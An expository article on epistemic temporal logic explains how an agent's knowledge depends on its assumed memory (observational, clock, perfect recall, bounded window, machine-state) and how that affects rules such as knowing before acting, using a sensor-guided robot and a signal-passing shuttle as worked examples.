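# What an agent knows under perfect, bounded and no memory, and when it knows enough to act

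## How a machine can be said to know something

Epistemic temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what agents know and how their knowledge changes over time. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a robot, a server process or a person. Computer scientists have used these languages since the 1980s, mostly to analyse distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate by exchanging messages and none has access to the whole system.

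Such agents work under partial observation. They get readings and messages, never the state of the world itself, and different situations can produce the same reading. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the example of a cash machine that is allowed to pay only customers in credit and has lost its connection to the bank. Alice has plenty of money in her account, but the machine must turn her away because it can't distinguish her from an overdrawn customer. If it paid Alice, it would pay that customer too.

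Many rules for machines allow an action only when the machine knows something. For example, a machine may pay only if it knows the customer is in credit, or stop only once it knows it is in the right place. To check whether a machine obeys such a rule, an engineer needs an exact account of what the machine knows, which depends on how much of the past it can remember.

### Runs, points and local states

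At any moment, the agents and their environment are together in a global state, which has one component for each agent and one for the environment. The environment's component covers everything relevant that the agents do not hold themselves, such as messages in transit or a broken cable. A run is one complete possible history, which assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point, written (r, t), is a run r at a time t. A system is the set R of runs that count as possible.

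The agent's own component is its local state, meaning everything the analyst credits it with having available at that point. Moses suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the local state should hold whatever information the agent may use in deciding what to do. This could be the full contents of a memory, the entire sequence of past observations, or the current sensor reading alone. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, call a rule that turns a run into the agent's local states a "view", and they treat the view as a choice separate from the model of the environment.

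Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. Knowledge then needs only one more line. The agent knows φ at a point, written K φ, when φ holds at every point where the agent has the same local state:

The agent knows φ, written K φ, at a point (r, t) of a system R if and only if φ is true at every point of R that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, t).

The symbol ⊨ stands for "makes true". Where there are several agents, K carries a subscript for the one who knows.

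For example, a pump draws water from a tank that is empty, half full or full, and running dry ruins the pump. The controller has a single float sensor, which reads "high" when the tank is full and "low" otherwise. To leave memory aside for now, suppose the water level never changes within a run, so there are only three runs, and let the controller's local state be the current sensor reading. Let φ be "there is water in the tank".

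| Level | Reading | φ | K φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | low | false | false |
| Half full | low | true | false |
| Full | high | true | true |

When the tank is full, every point with the same reading has water, so the controller knows φ. When the tank is half full, there is also water, but an empty tank gives the same "low" reading, and one point without water is enough to make K φ false. K φ is false at both levels that read "low", so whenever the reading is "low", the controller knows that it does not know φ.

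Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so K obeys the axioms of S5, the standard logic of idealised knowledge. Whatever the agent knows is true. It knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, and it knows whether it knows a given fact. The first of these properties holds even for real machines, whose sensors fail, as long as the model includes the failures. If the float can stick at "high", R must include the runs in which it sticks over an empty tank, and the agent then cannot know from a "high" reading that the tank contains water.

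### Two rules about knowing and acting

Rules of conduct apply throughout a run, so the language needs a way to talk about time. The operator G, which many texts draw as a small box, means "always". G ψ holds at a point when ψ holds there and at every later point of the same run. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, define it using the operator "until". "Eventually ψ" is short for "true until ψ", and "always ψ" is short for "not eventually not ψ".

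Take an action, act, with a precondition φ. Two different rules connect them:

- The know-before-acting requirement, G(act → K φ): the agent performs the action only at points where it knows φ.
- The act-when-known requirement, G(K φ → act): whenever the agent knows φ, it performs the action.

An agent meets a requirement if the formula holds at the start of every run. A controller that pumps exactly when the reading is "high" meets both requirements. One that never pumps meets the first trivially but fails the second. One that always pumps fails the first, even in the run where the tank is half full and pumping does no harm.

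That last case separates G(act → K φ) from the plainer rule G(act → φ), which mentions only the facts and which an inspector can check one run at a time. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, observes that a specification about knowledge is a property of the entire set of runs, because what an agent knows at one point depends on what happens at other points. An inspector therefore cannot establish from the log of a single harmless run that the agent knew it was safe to act.

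Over the whole set of runs, the two rules are equivalent if the agent's local state determines whether it acts. Moses proves this as the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle: if φ is a necessary condition for an action, then knowing φ is also a necessary condition. Suppose the agent acts at a point where it does not know φ. By the definition of K, φ is false at some point with the same local state. The agent also acts at that point, because its local state determines whether it acts, so φ was not a necessary condition. This is why the cash machine needs to know about Alice's credit even though the bank's specification contains nothing about knowledge.

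The condition is that the agent's local state determines whether it acts. Moses calls such an action "conscious". A deterministic agent that moves at every step meets the condition, provided the analyst includes in the local state everything the agent acts on. Suppose the pump controller also gets a signal from the delivery lorry, but the analyst's local state contains only the float reading. The controller can then satisfy G(act → φ) in every run, acting only when φ is true, and still violate G(act → K φ) in the analyst's model, because the float reading alone may not establish φ.

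No matching theorem exists for the requirement that an agent act once it knows enough, because an agent can have all the information it needs and still do nothing. Moses therefore divides the engineer's job into getting the information to the agent and making sure the agent detects that it has the information.

### Correlation instead of stored sentences

A float sensor and a relay can be said to know something if knowledge is analysed as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called this the situated-automata approach. He contrasted it with the usual test in artificial intelligence in the early 1980s, which was more demanding. Under that test, a machine knew a fact if its state encoded the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or if the rules of some logic could derive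 such a sentence from other stored sentences. In the situated-automata approach, the analyst uses logic to describe the machine, but the machine need not contain any. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, applied this approach to gates and delays. They treated each component of a circuit as an agent, and pointed out that knowledge defined by correlation satisfies S5 without any stored formulas.

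Their motive was practical, because a robot that has to react continuously does not have time to derive facts from a database of premises and keep that database consistent with a changing world. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) gives the full definition. Suppose a location a in the machine, such as a register, currently holds the value v. Let M(v) be the set of all pairs of a possible world and a time at which a holds v. The location carries the information that φ if φ holds at every pair in M(v). This is the definition of K φ with the register in place of the agent. Two locations together carry the information that φ if φ holds at every pair in the intersection of their sets, so a machine made of parts carries at least what each part carries.

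In one of the report's examples, a register holds a lower bound on the age of a man called Fred. If it holds 20, it carries the information that Fred is at least 20. If people of 18 and over can vote in every possible world, the register also carries the information that Fred can vote, even if nothing in it stands for voting. Any value that varies reliably with a fact can carry information about it, and infinitely many facts can follow from one finite value.

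Researchers on distributed systems worked with the same idea. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes the two approaches, adopts the situated-automata one, and states it for runs and local states. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1995) made this model, called interpreted systems, a common framework for the field. Both works stress that this notion of knowledge is external, meaning that someone reasoning about the system ascribes knowledge to the agent, which need not be able to compute that knowledge or answer questions from it.

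### Information carried and information used

Knowledge in this sense is information that a state carries, which can be far more than the agent uses. In Moses's example, a bedside lamp's switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is dark but does nothing with that information. An agent also need not be able to compute what it knows. A program that stores the product of two very large primes knows both factors, whether or not it could find them.

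So K sets an upper bound on the information an agent can use. An agent whose behaviour depends only on its local state must behave the same way at any two points that share that state, so it cannot respond to a difference the state does not carry. It can, however, ignore a difference the state does carry. If K φ fails, an agent that acts on φ risks φ being false, however clever it is. Even when K φ holds, the information was available but may have played no part in the agent's decision.

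Philosophers have objected that S5 does not describe human knowledge, since people miss consequences of what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues accept that the axioms are controversial for some notions of knowledge, but reply that they are harmless for this one because it concerns what an agent's state rules out, not how the agent reasons. This reply works as long as "know" keeps its technical meaning, in which K φ does not imply that the agent has realised that φ.

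K quantifies over the points of R, so the same local state can also carry different information in different systems. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and it arrives at time 2. Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has it if every message in the system arrives in exactly one step, but not if messages can get lost, even though the run is the same in both cases.

Physical facts, such as reliable cables, limit the possible runs, and so do the rules that the agents follow. Moses describes four agents in a line, each with a number, where the first has to print the largest. The first agent holds 75 and receives the message "100" from its neighbour. If the neighbour reports only its own number, an agent further down the line may still hold a larger one. If instead each agent waits for the number from the agent beyond it and passes on the larger of that number and its own, the first agent knows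 from this one message that 100 is the largest. Its local state could be identical in both cases, but the protocols differ, and so do the sets of runs that could have produced the message.

An agent's own policy limits the runs in the same way, so what the agent knows depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. If a robot always stops at a certain wall, no run takes it past the wall, and the analyst excludes points beyond it when working out what the robot's sensor readings mean.

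### Knowledge-based programs

A knowledge-based program can include tests of what the agent knows, as in "if K φ then act". An agent that follows this line acts at exactly the points where it knows φ, and so meets both requirements. The notation appeals to designers because it shows the reason for an action and lets them work out the details of sensors and messages later.

A computer can't directly run a program that tests for K φ, meaning that the agent knows φ, because the test needs the whole set of runs, which depends on how the program behaves. An ordinary test, such as whether x = 0, needs only the agent's variables. Halpern illustrates this with the one-line loop "if K(x = 0), then add 1 to y", where y starts at 0. If the agent can read x, the loop does the same as the ordinary program without the K. If x is hidden and might have any value, the agent never knows that x = 0, so y stays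 at 0. If x is hidden but 0 is its only possible starting value, the agent always knows that x = 0, so y goes up at every step.

The last two cases bear on an objection that Halpern credits to Sanders, that ruling out some starting conditions should never make a correct program incorrect. This holds for an ordinary program with a specification that applies to each run separately, since ruling out starting conditions only removes runs, but it can fail for a knowledge-based program. The specification "y stays at 0" holds when x could be anything and fails when x must be 0. Halpern regards this as a feature, and it is hard to see how it could be otherwise, because an agent that acts on what it knows will act differently when there is less to be uncertain about. Halpern adds that the same thing can happen with ordinary programs once the specification itself mentions knowledge. The controller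 that pumps only on "high" meets the act-when-known requirement as long as the tank may be empty. If the tank can never be empty, the controller also knows there is water when the reading is "low", and it breaks the requirement by not pumping.

To implement a knowledge-based program, a programmer replaces each knowledge test with an ordinary test on the agent's local state. The two tests must be equivalent in the runs that the finished program generates. This makes the definition of an implementation circular, like an equation with the unknown on both sides, so a program may have one implementation, several or none.

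Fagin and colleagues, in their textbook, describe a robot that starts at position 0 on a track. Its surroundings push it forward one place at a time, at moments it does not control, and the only action it can take is to halt. Its sensor is accurate to within one place, and its local state is the current reading. The robot should stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its program is "if K(the position is 2, 3 or 4) then halt".

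In one implementation, the robot halts when the reading is 3, which is possible only at positions 2, 3 and 4. The robot may pass through this region without getting a 3, so it reaches positions 5 and 6 in some runs. A reading of 4 might then come from position 5, and a reading of 5 from position 6. The robot therefore can't know from either reading that it is in the region, and it is right not to halt.

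The other implementation halts on a reading of 3, 4 or 5. The sensor must give one of those readings at position 4, so this robot does not get past 4 in any run. A reading of 5 can therefore come only from position 4, so the robot knows that it is in the region and is right to halt. Each policy makes true the knowledge claims it relies on. Both robots halt only inside the region, but only the second is certain to halt. The first may pass through the region without halting and continue down the track.

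The textbook also has a program with no implementation, which amounts to "set the bit to 1 if you know that you never will". For these reasons the textbook treats a knowledge-based program as a high-level specification, which ordinary programs may or may not satisfy. An engineer who writes "halt once you know you are in the region" has not yet settled what the robot will do. Huang and van der Meyden rely on a condition that removes this ambiguity. If the knowledge tests contain no temporal operators and the agents always know the time, there is exactly one implementation, apart from differences that never affect behaviour.

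## Five memory assumptions compared on one robot

A view determines how much of the past an agent can use to work out what is true now. Analysts mostly choose among five views. In the formulas below, oₜ is the agent's observation at time t, starting from t = 0. The last column gives the local state at time 3 of an agent whose observations so far are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Semantics | Local state at time t | After the readings 0, 1, 1, 2 |
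|---|---|---|
| Observational | oₜ | 2 |
| Clock | (t, oₜ) | time 3, reading 2 |
| Synchronous perfect recall | (o₀, …, oₜ) | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Bounded-window | (oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ), or the whole history if it is shorter | 1, 2 (for k = 1) |
| Machine-state | (mₜ, oₜ), where mₜ is what the memory holds | depends on the machine |

Huang and van der Meyden give the first three formulas. Observational semantics describes an agent with no memory beyond its present input. It is the usual choice in epistemic model checkers, which are programs that check whether a formula about knowledge holds in every run of a modelled system. Of the four that Huang and van der Meyden listed in 2013, three supported only observational semantics, so an analyst using one of those three had to assume that the agent remembered nothing beyond its present input.

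Clock semantics differs from observational semantics only in that the agent also knows the time. Huang and van der Meyden (2011), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, justify it by noting that many real systems contain clocks and use them, for example to stop waiting for an overdue reply.

Synchronous perfect recall gives the agent a complete log, whose length tells it how many ticks have passed. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu (2020), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall*, note that security analysts normally assume an attacker has this much memory, since the attacker may keep every message that passes by. Halpern and colleagues observe that perfect recall generally requires an unbounded number of local states, so a machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot have it in every system.

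Belardinelli and colleagues study bounded windows as an approximation to perfect recall. With k = 0, the window holds one observation, which gives observational semantics again. A longer window holds the whole history until it fills up, so for the first few ticks the agent knows as much as one with perfect recall.

For machine-state semantics, the analyst has to describe the memory itself. It starts with some fixed content m₀, and an update rule u then produces each new content from the old one and the latest observation:

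mₜ₊₁ = u(mₜ, oₜ)

The memory might be a counter, a single bit, a vector of numbers or a text. *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025) defines a view as any function of the sequence of states so far, which covers all five memory assumptions.

An agent with asynchronous perfect recall has no clock, so it remembers every change in its observations but can't tell how long each observation lasted. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, obtain its local state by collapsing each unbroken series of identical observations into one, so xxyyxxx becomes xyx. An agent that has read 0, 1, 1, 2 has the local state 0, 1, 2, and would have the same state if the 1 had lasted one tick or ten. Halpern and colleagues also define perfect recall this way and treat access to a clock as a separate property,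 so "perfect recall" alone can mean recall with or without a clock.

### From coarse to fine

One view is at least as fine as another if any two points with the same local state under the first also have the same local state under the second. With the finer view, the agent can rule out every point that it could rule out with the coarser one, and perhaps more. So if φ is true at every point left under the coarser view, it is also true at every point left under the finer one. The agent therefore knows at least as much about its surroundings with the finer view.

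This holds for facts about the world, but can fail for facts about the agent's own ignorance. The pump controller with a "low" reading knows that it does not know whether there is water. A controller with a better memory might know that there is water, and then it would no longer have that knowledge of its own ignorance. The claim also requires the set of runs to stay the same. If an engineer gives a machine more memory and the machine then behaves differently, the runs change, and the two states of knowledge belong to different systems.

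Observational semantics is the coarsest of these views and synchronous perfect recall is the finest. Windows, clock semantics and asynchronous perfect recall lie in between, on separate branches of this ordering. Each window is at least as fine as any shorter one.

In general, neither a clock nor a window of two or more readings is finer than the other. The clock can separate two points with the same recent readings but different times, and the window can separate two points with the same time and current reading but different previous readings. Asynchronous perfect recall is not comparable with either, because it can keep a reading that has dropped out of the window but lose a repetition that both the clock and the window would show.

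How much an agent knows under machine-state semantics depends on how it updates its memory. An empty memory gives the observational view, and a memory that stores every observation gives synchronous perfect recall. Any memory computed from the observations alone falls between the two. If the machine also stores something else, such as the results of its own coin tosses, this ordering holds only if the analyst counts those results as observations.

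### A robot that halts on a reading of 3

*MCK* (Gammie and van der Meyden, 2004) introduced the model checker of that name with an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot starts at position 0 on a track with positions 0 to 7 and moves forward one position at every tick until it halts. Its sensor reads 0 at the start, and after that it reads the true position, one less or one more. The robot should stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4, and its program halts it as soon as the reading is 3 or more. The textbook robot that halts on 3, 4 or 5 has the same policy, but it moves at irregular moments instead of at every tick.

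Let "goal" stand for "the position is 2, 3 or 4", and let ↔ mean "if and only if". Gammie and van der Meyden wanted to verify that the program is the best the robot can do with its observations, which they expressed as:

G(reading ≥ 3 ↔ K goal)

The left-to-right direction of the formula requires the robot to know that it is in the goal whenever the reading is 3 or more. This is the know-before-acting requirement, because the robot halts on exactly those readings. The right-to-left direction requires a reading of 3 or more whenever the robot knows that it is in the goal. For a robot that has not yet halted, this is the act-when-known requirement.

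Under observational semantics, the robot must consider every position that could produce its current reading at any time in any run.

| Reading | Possible positions | Knows it is in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| 1 | 1, 2 | no |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | yes |

As with the textbook robot, halting on these readings keeps the robot from passing position 4, so it is always inside the goal when it reads 4 or 5. The "yes" rows are those with readings of 3 or more, so MCK finds the formula true.

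MCK then checked the same equivalence under synchronous perfect recall, only at time 2, and this time it was false. Perfect recall is much harder to check, and the 2004 version of MCK could check it only a fixed number of steps ahead.

The reason is that the robot's movement reveals its position. At time 1, it is at position 1 and the reading can't be more than 2, so the robot never halts that early. It is therefore at position 2 at time 2 in every run. An agent that remembers all its readings can count them. After three readings, including the one at the start, it knows that two ticks have passed and that it is in the goal, whatever the sensor shows, which may well be 1 or 2.

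The left-to-right half of the formula still holds, since the robot knows that it is in the goal whenever it halts, but the other half fails because it no longer always halts when it knows this. The robot behaves the same way in both checks because its program uses only the current reading. The analyst has changed which information counts as the robot's. An agent that used the full history could have halted sooner. The delay is small here, since the robot halts at time 4 at the latest, two ticks after it first enters the goal.

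If an engineer instead starts from the knowledge-based program "if K goal then halt" and assumes perfect recall, the result is a different robot, which halts at time 2 in every run and does not need its sensor.

### What the robot knows at time 2

The views differ in how much the robot can use, from the current reading alone to the full history. The reading at time 1 can be 0, 1 or 2, and the reading at time 2 can be 1, 2 or 3, which makes nine pairs. The robot is at position 2 in all nine. The table shows whether the robot knows that it is in the goal, given the original program.

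| Reading at time 1 | Reading at time 2 | Current reading | Last two readings | Asynchronous perfect recall | Clock, last three readings, or synchronous perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0 | 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
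| 2 | 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The clock alone is enough, because the robot is at position 2 at time 2 in every run. A robot with a clock and a broken sensor would know as much about its arrival as one with a complete log.

Two readings are enough in seven of the nine cases. They fail when the earlier reading is 0 and the later one is 1 or 2, because the sensor also shows 0 at the start. A window containing 0 and then 1 could belong to time 1, when the robot is still at position 1. An earlier reading of 1 or 2 can't be from the start, so at least one tick had passed by then, and the robot has since moved into the goal or was there already. When the later reading is 3, the robot doesn't need the earlier one.

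Three readings settle all nine cases. The robot has three readings only from time 2 onwards, and from then on it is in the goal in every run. This result depends on what the window holds before it is full. If an engineer filled the empty slots with copies of the first reading, a robot that has read 0 and then 1 would hold 0, 0, 1 at time 1, just as a robot that has read 0, 0 and 1 would at time 2. Three readings, or any longer window filled this way, would then do no better than two.

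Asynchronous perfect recall succeeds in only five cases, fewer than a window of two readings does, although it covers the whole run. If the sensor shows 0, 1, 1, the agent's local state is 0, 1, the same as one tick earlier, so the agent can't tell the two situations apart. It knows that it has arrived only if the reading is 3 or has changed twice.

Under machine-state semantics, the answer depends on what the robot stores. A three-valued counter that goes from 0 to 2 and then stops is enough in all nine cases. If the robot instead stores one bit recording whether any earlier reading was 3 or more, the bit is still off at time 2, and the robot knows no more than it would from the current reading alone. The bit is much more useful when the robot moves less regularly.

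### Keeping what it knew

The views also differ in whether knowledge lasts from one tick to the next. Let X φ mean that φ holds at the next step. An agent with synchronous perfect recall satisfies the following axiom for every φ:

K X φ → X K φ

If the agent knows that φ will hold at the next step, then at the next step it knows φ. Halpern and colleagues prove that such agents need no other axiom about how knowledge and time interact. Together with S5 and the standard axioms for linear time, this axiom yields every formula of the language that is valid for these agents.

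The axiom follows from the definition of K. Suppose that at time t the agent knows φ will hold at the next step. At time t + 1, take any point that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. The local state includes the time, so this other point is also at time t + 1. The local state also includes the earlier history, so new observations can't restore a possibility the agent has ruled out. The agent therefore couldn't distinguish the two runs at time t either. Because it knew then that φ would hold at the next step, φ holds at this other point. This is true of every point the agent considers possible at time t + 1, so it knows φ.

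The axiom fails for the MCK robot when its memory is a window of two readings. Suppose the sensor shows 0, 0, 1 at times 0, 1 and 2. At time 1, the window contains 0, 0. The sensor can't show 0 at position 2 or beyond, so this window occurs only at time 1, and the robot knows that its next step will take it into the goal. At time 2, the first 0 drops out and the window contains 0, 1. The same window occurs at time 1 in runs where the sensor shows 1 at position 1, so the robot no longer knows that it is in the goal, although it knew at time 1 that it would be.

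A clock by itself also breaks the axiom, but a different fact is needed to show this. Suppose the sensor reads 3 at time 2. The robot can tell from the clock that it is at position 2, and it is about to halt, so it knows it will be at position 2 at the next step. At time 3 the sensor reads 2. From only the time and this reading, the robot can't tell whether it halted at position 2 or moved on to position 3 after a lower reading at time 2. A full history would include the earlier reading of 3, so the robot would know it had halted at position 2.

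This example also shows why clocks and windows are not comparable. With the readings 3, 2 in its window, the robot knows that it has halted, which it could not know from the clock and the current reading. With 0, 1 in its window at time 2, it doesn't know that it is in the goal, but it would know this from the clock.

Asynchronous perfect recall doesn't give the robot the time, which the proof also needs. If the sensor shows 1 at time 1, the local state is 0, 1. This local state occurs only at times 1 and 2, and the next step from either leaves the robot in the goal, so the robot knows that it will be in the goal next. If the sensor then shows 1 again, the local state does not change, and the robot can't tell that it has taken the step. Halpern and colleagues show that a weaker principle, K G φ → G K φ, holds without a clock. If an agent knows that φ will hold from now on, it will always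 know φ.

With a badly chosen memory, the robot can know something at one tick and no longer know it at the next. Suppose the robot stores a bit that starts at 0 and flips at every tick. At time 2, the bit is 0 and the reading is at least 1, so the time must be even and at least 2, and the robot knows that it is in the goal. At time 3, the bit is 1, as it was at time 1, and a reading of 2 is possible at both times, so with that reading the robot no longer knows that it is in the goal, although it still is.

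### When the robot may stand still

A clock helps in this example only because the robot moves regularly. Gammie and van der Meyden also tried a version in which the robot may move forward or stay where it is at each tick, but can't stay still for ever. Under perfect recall, the equivalence between "reading at least 3" and "knows it is in the goal" is now true at time 2 but false again at time 3.

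At time 2, the robot could be at position 0, 1 or 2. A reading of 3 is possible only at position 2. If both readings so far are 0, 1 or 2, the robot may have moved to position 1 and stayed there, since the sensor can show any of those values at position 1. Remembering the reading at time 1 does not rule this out, so the robot knows it is in the goal only if the current reading is 3, as the formula requires.

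At time 3, the formula fails in one kind of run, where the sensor shows 3 at time 2, the robot halts at position 2, and the sensor then shows 1 or 2. An agent with perfect recall remembers the 3 and knows that it is still in the goal, although the current reading is below 3. If the sensor has never shown 3 or more, the robot may still be waiting at position 1, however long the run has lasted.

Perfect recall therefore fails the formula for a different reason in each version. When the robot moves at every tick, it can work out its position by counting the readings. If it can stand still, counting gives only the farthest it could have gone, and the useful part of the history is whether a reading of 3 or more has occurred. In this version, adding a clock to the current reading doesn't help the robot know any more about the goal.

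A window helps only while the decisive reading is still inside it. A robot that has halted at position 2 can go on reading 1 for any number of ticks, and once the 3 has dropped out, its window looks the same as that of a robot waiting at position 1. No fixed window is therefore long enough for every run. A single bit that records whether any reading has been 3 or more gives the robot as much knowledge about the goal as perfect recall would. In these two examples, what the robot stores matters more than how much it stores. A clock is no help in this version, whereas in the original a clock is enough and the bit is useless at time 2.

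### Stopping when it knows it has arrived

The robot comes from research on motion planning, where engineers decide when a robot with imprecise controls and sensors should stop. Brafman, Latombe and Shoham (1993), in *Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning*, asked when a "sound and complete" termination condition exists for a given start and goal. A sound condition never stops the robot outside the goal, and a complete one always stops it eventually. They gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a class of simple motion plans, and used a logic of knowledge and time to extend the analysis to a broader class. Moses joined them for a 1994 version, *Knowledge as a tool in motion planning and uncertainty*.

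The rule "halt when you know you are in the goal" is always sound, because whatever a robot knows is true. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (2016) makes this point for a similar robot, whose rule guarantees that it halts at position 2 or beyond, whatever the details of the sensor. The same argument applies to every memory assumption. A poorer memory makes the robot halt later or not at all, but never outside the goal.

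Completeness has two meanings in this literature. In motion planning, it concerns whether the robot stops. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes a version of the textbook robot and calls halting on a reading of 3 or more a sound and complete solution. Gammie and van der Meyden call a test of knowledge complete if it is positive whenever the robot knows. Under perfect recall, the threshold of 3 is incomplete in this second sense. It is still complete in the first, because the MCK robot stops in the goal in every run.

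The failure under perfect recall is no reason to change the program if an engineer only wants the robot to end up in the right place. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses (2000) argue that sound but incomplete tests of knowledge may often be sufficient in practice, since working out everything that a local state implies can take a great deal of computation. In an example from the 2016 abstract, the goal region runs from 2 to 10 and the sensor is accurate to within one place. Halting on a reading of 4 or more keeps the robot safe but does not implement "halt as soon as you know", because the robot already knows it is in the goal region on a reading of 3. If the analyst assumes perfect recall, the MCK robot's threshold of 3 is likewise safe but somewhat late.

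The memory assumption has a more visible effect when halting is not permanent. In Gammie's version of the textbook robot, a halt holds the robot in place for only one tick. Gammie wrote an algorithm that turns the rule "halt if you know you are in the goal, otherwise do nothing" into a working controller. The algorithm has a computer-checked proof of correctness, and Gammie ran it under both clock semantics and synchronous perfect recall.

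With perfect recall, once the robot has learned that it is in the goal, it halts at every tick from then on. With clock semantics, the robot effectively halts whenever it reads 3 or more, so it can alternate forever between halting and not halting. At position 2, for example, it may read 3 and halt, then read 1 and let the environment push it to position 3. It does not overshoot the goal, because every reading at position 4 is at least 3, so it always halts there. Under both assumptions, the robot reaches the goal and stays in it if the environment keeps pushing, but it is sure to stay where it first halted only with perfect recall.

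## When the memory assumption changes whether an agent knows before it acts

Whether an agent satisfies a rule about knowledge can depend on how much memory the analyst assumes it has, even if its behavior stays the same. The robot that halts on a reading of 3 met the act-when-known requirement under observational semantics but not under perfect recall, and it met the know-before-acting requirement under both. Assuming more memory can make the act-when-known requirement harder to meet and the know-before-acting requirement easier.

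### What carries over from one view to another

As long as the set of runs stays the same, a finer view never takes away knowledge of a fact about the world. Any point the agent cannot rule out under the finer view is also one it cannot rule out under the coarser view. So if φ holds at every point the agent cannot rule out under the coarser view, it also holds at every such point under the finer view. This monotonicity rule applies to any φ without knowledge operators.

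Changing the view does not change when the agent acts, because actions are part of the run. The rule therefore has a consequence for each requirement:

- G(act → K φ) carries over from coarse views to fine ones. If the agent knows φ at every point where it acts, it still knows φ at those points with a better memory.
- G(K φ → act) carries over from fine views to coarse ones. With a worse memory, the agent knows φ at the same points or fewer, and it already acts at all of them.

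This is useful to an engineer whose model checker supports only observational semantics, the coarsest of the five. If the know-before-acting requirement holds there, it holds under all five. If it fails there, it may still hold for an agent that remembers more. If the act-when-known requirement fails there, it fails under all five, but if it holds there, it may still fail for an agent that remembers more. Under perfect recall, a failure of know-before-acting or a pass of act-when-known applies to all five, as long as the machine computes its memory from its observations alone. Belardinelli and colleagues prove a related theorem for windows of increasing length.

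### Rules about not knowing

A finer view can remove ignorance, so a rule that contains ¬K φ, where ¬ means "not", may not carry over from a coarse view to a finer one. "Ask if you do not know" is G(¬K φ → ask). It is equivalent to G(¬ask → K φ), which lets the agent skip asking only when it knows φ, so it does carry over from coarse to fine. "Ask only if you do not know" is G(ask → ¬K φ), which spares people needless questions and carries over from fine to coarse. A designer who wants the agent to ask exactly when it does not know φ needs both rules. Together they carry over in neither direction, so the designer has to check them under the view they are meant for.

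If a designer derives the agent's policy from the rule, an agent with a poorer memory will ask more often and receive more answers, so its runs will differ from those of an agent with a better memory. The monotonicity rule then no longer applies, because it compares two views of the same runs.

A system keeps φ secret if an eavesdropper never knows it, which is written G ¬K φ, where K stands for what the eavesdropper knows. A system that keeps φ from an eavesdropper with perfect recall also keeps it from one with a worse memory, so assuming perfect recall is the cautious choice.

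| Rule | Formula | Carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Know before acting | G(act → K φ) | coarse to fine |
| Act when known | G(K φ → act) | fine to coarse |
| Ask if you do not know | G(¬K φ → ask) | coarse to fine |
| Ask only if you do not know | G(ask → ¬K φ) | fine to coarse |
| Keep φ secret | G ¬K φ | fine to coarse |

Other definitions of secrecy are harder to handle when the observer forgets. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* gives an example in which agent 1 knows the whole run at time 0 but not afterwards. Agent 2 keeps its secrets from agent 1 if the definition compares their states at the same moment, but not if it compares whole runs.

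A system that obeys a rule against learning when the agent has perfect recall may break it when the agent has a weaker memory, and the reverse can also happen. *Learning is Change in Knowledge* (Askarov and Chong, 2012) studies systems whose security policy changes over time, for example because users leave or data become more sensitive. Suppose a clerk may read a password until noon but must not learn it after noon, where learning means coming to know something one did not know a moment before. If the system shows the password in the morning and again in the afternoon, a clerk with perfect recall learns nothing in the afternoon. A clerk who has only the current observation has forgotten the password by then, so this clerk learns it again and breaks the rule. Now suppose the system shows nothing in the morning, half of the password at one o'clock and the other half at two. Only the clerk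 with perfect recall learns the whole password, so only that clerk breaks the rule.

Knowledge about other agents' knowledge follows the monotonicity rule as long as no negation is involved. If Alice knows that Bob knows φ, she still does when both have better memories, because Bob knows φ at least as often and Alice has no new possibilities to consider. The rule can fail for "Alice knows that Bob does not know φ", because Bob may know φ once his memory improves. For example, suppose Alice may leave a safe unattended only when she knows that Bob does not know the combination. A policy that meets this requirement can violate it if Bob is given a better memory. If only Alice's memory improves, the monotonicity rule still applies, because what Bob knows in each situation stays the same.

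### A signal seen once

An automated shuttle passes a green or red signal at time 0. It then makes n observations, where n is at least 1, that give no information about the signal's colour. The last, at time n, shows a marker board at a junction. The shuttle stores one bit, 1 for green and 0 for red, so that it can enter the junction if the signal was green and stop if it was red. The bit doesn't indicate when to act, so the shuttle also needs the marker board as a cue, but the board looks the same after either colour.

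Let φ be "the signal was green" and let act be "enter the junction". The shuttle acts only at time n in the green run. The know-before-acting requirement holds if no point in the red run has the same local state.

| Semantics | Local state when the shuttle enters | Same state in the red run? | Knows φ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | marker | yes | no |
| Clock | time n, marker | yes | no |
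| Bounded-window, k less than n | the last k+1 observations, without the signal | yes | no |
| Bounded-window, k at least n | green, the blanks, marker | no | yes |
| Synchronous perfect recall | green, the blanks, marker | no | yes |
| Machine-state | bit 1, marker | no | yes |

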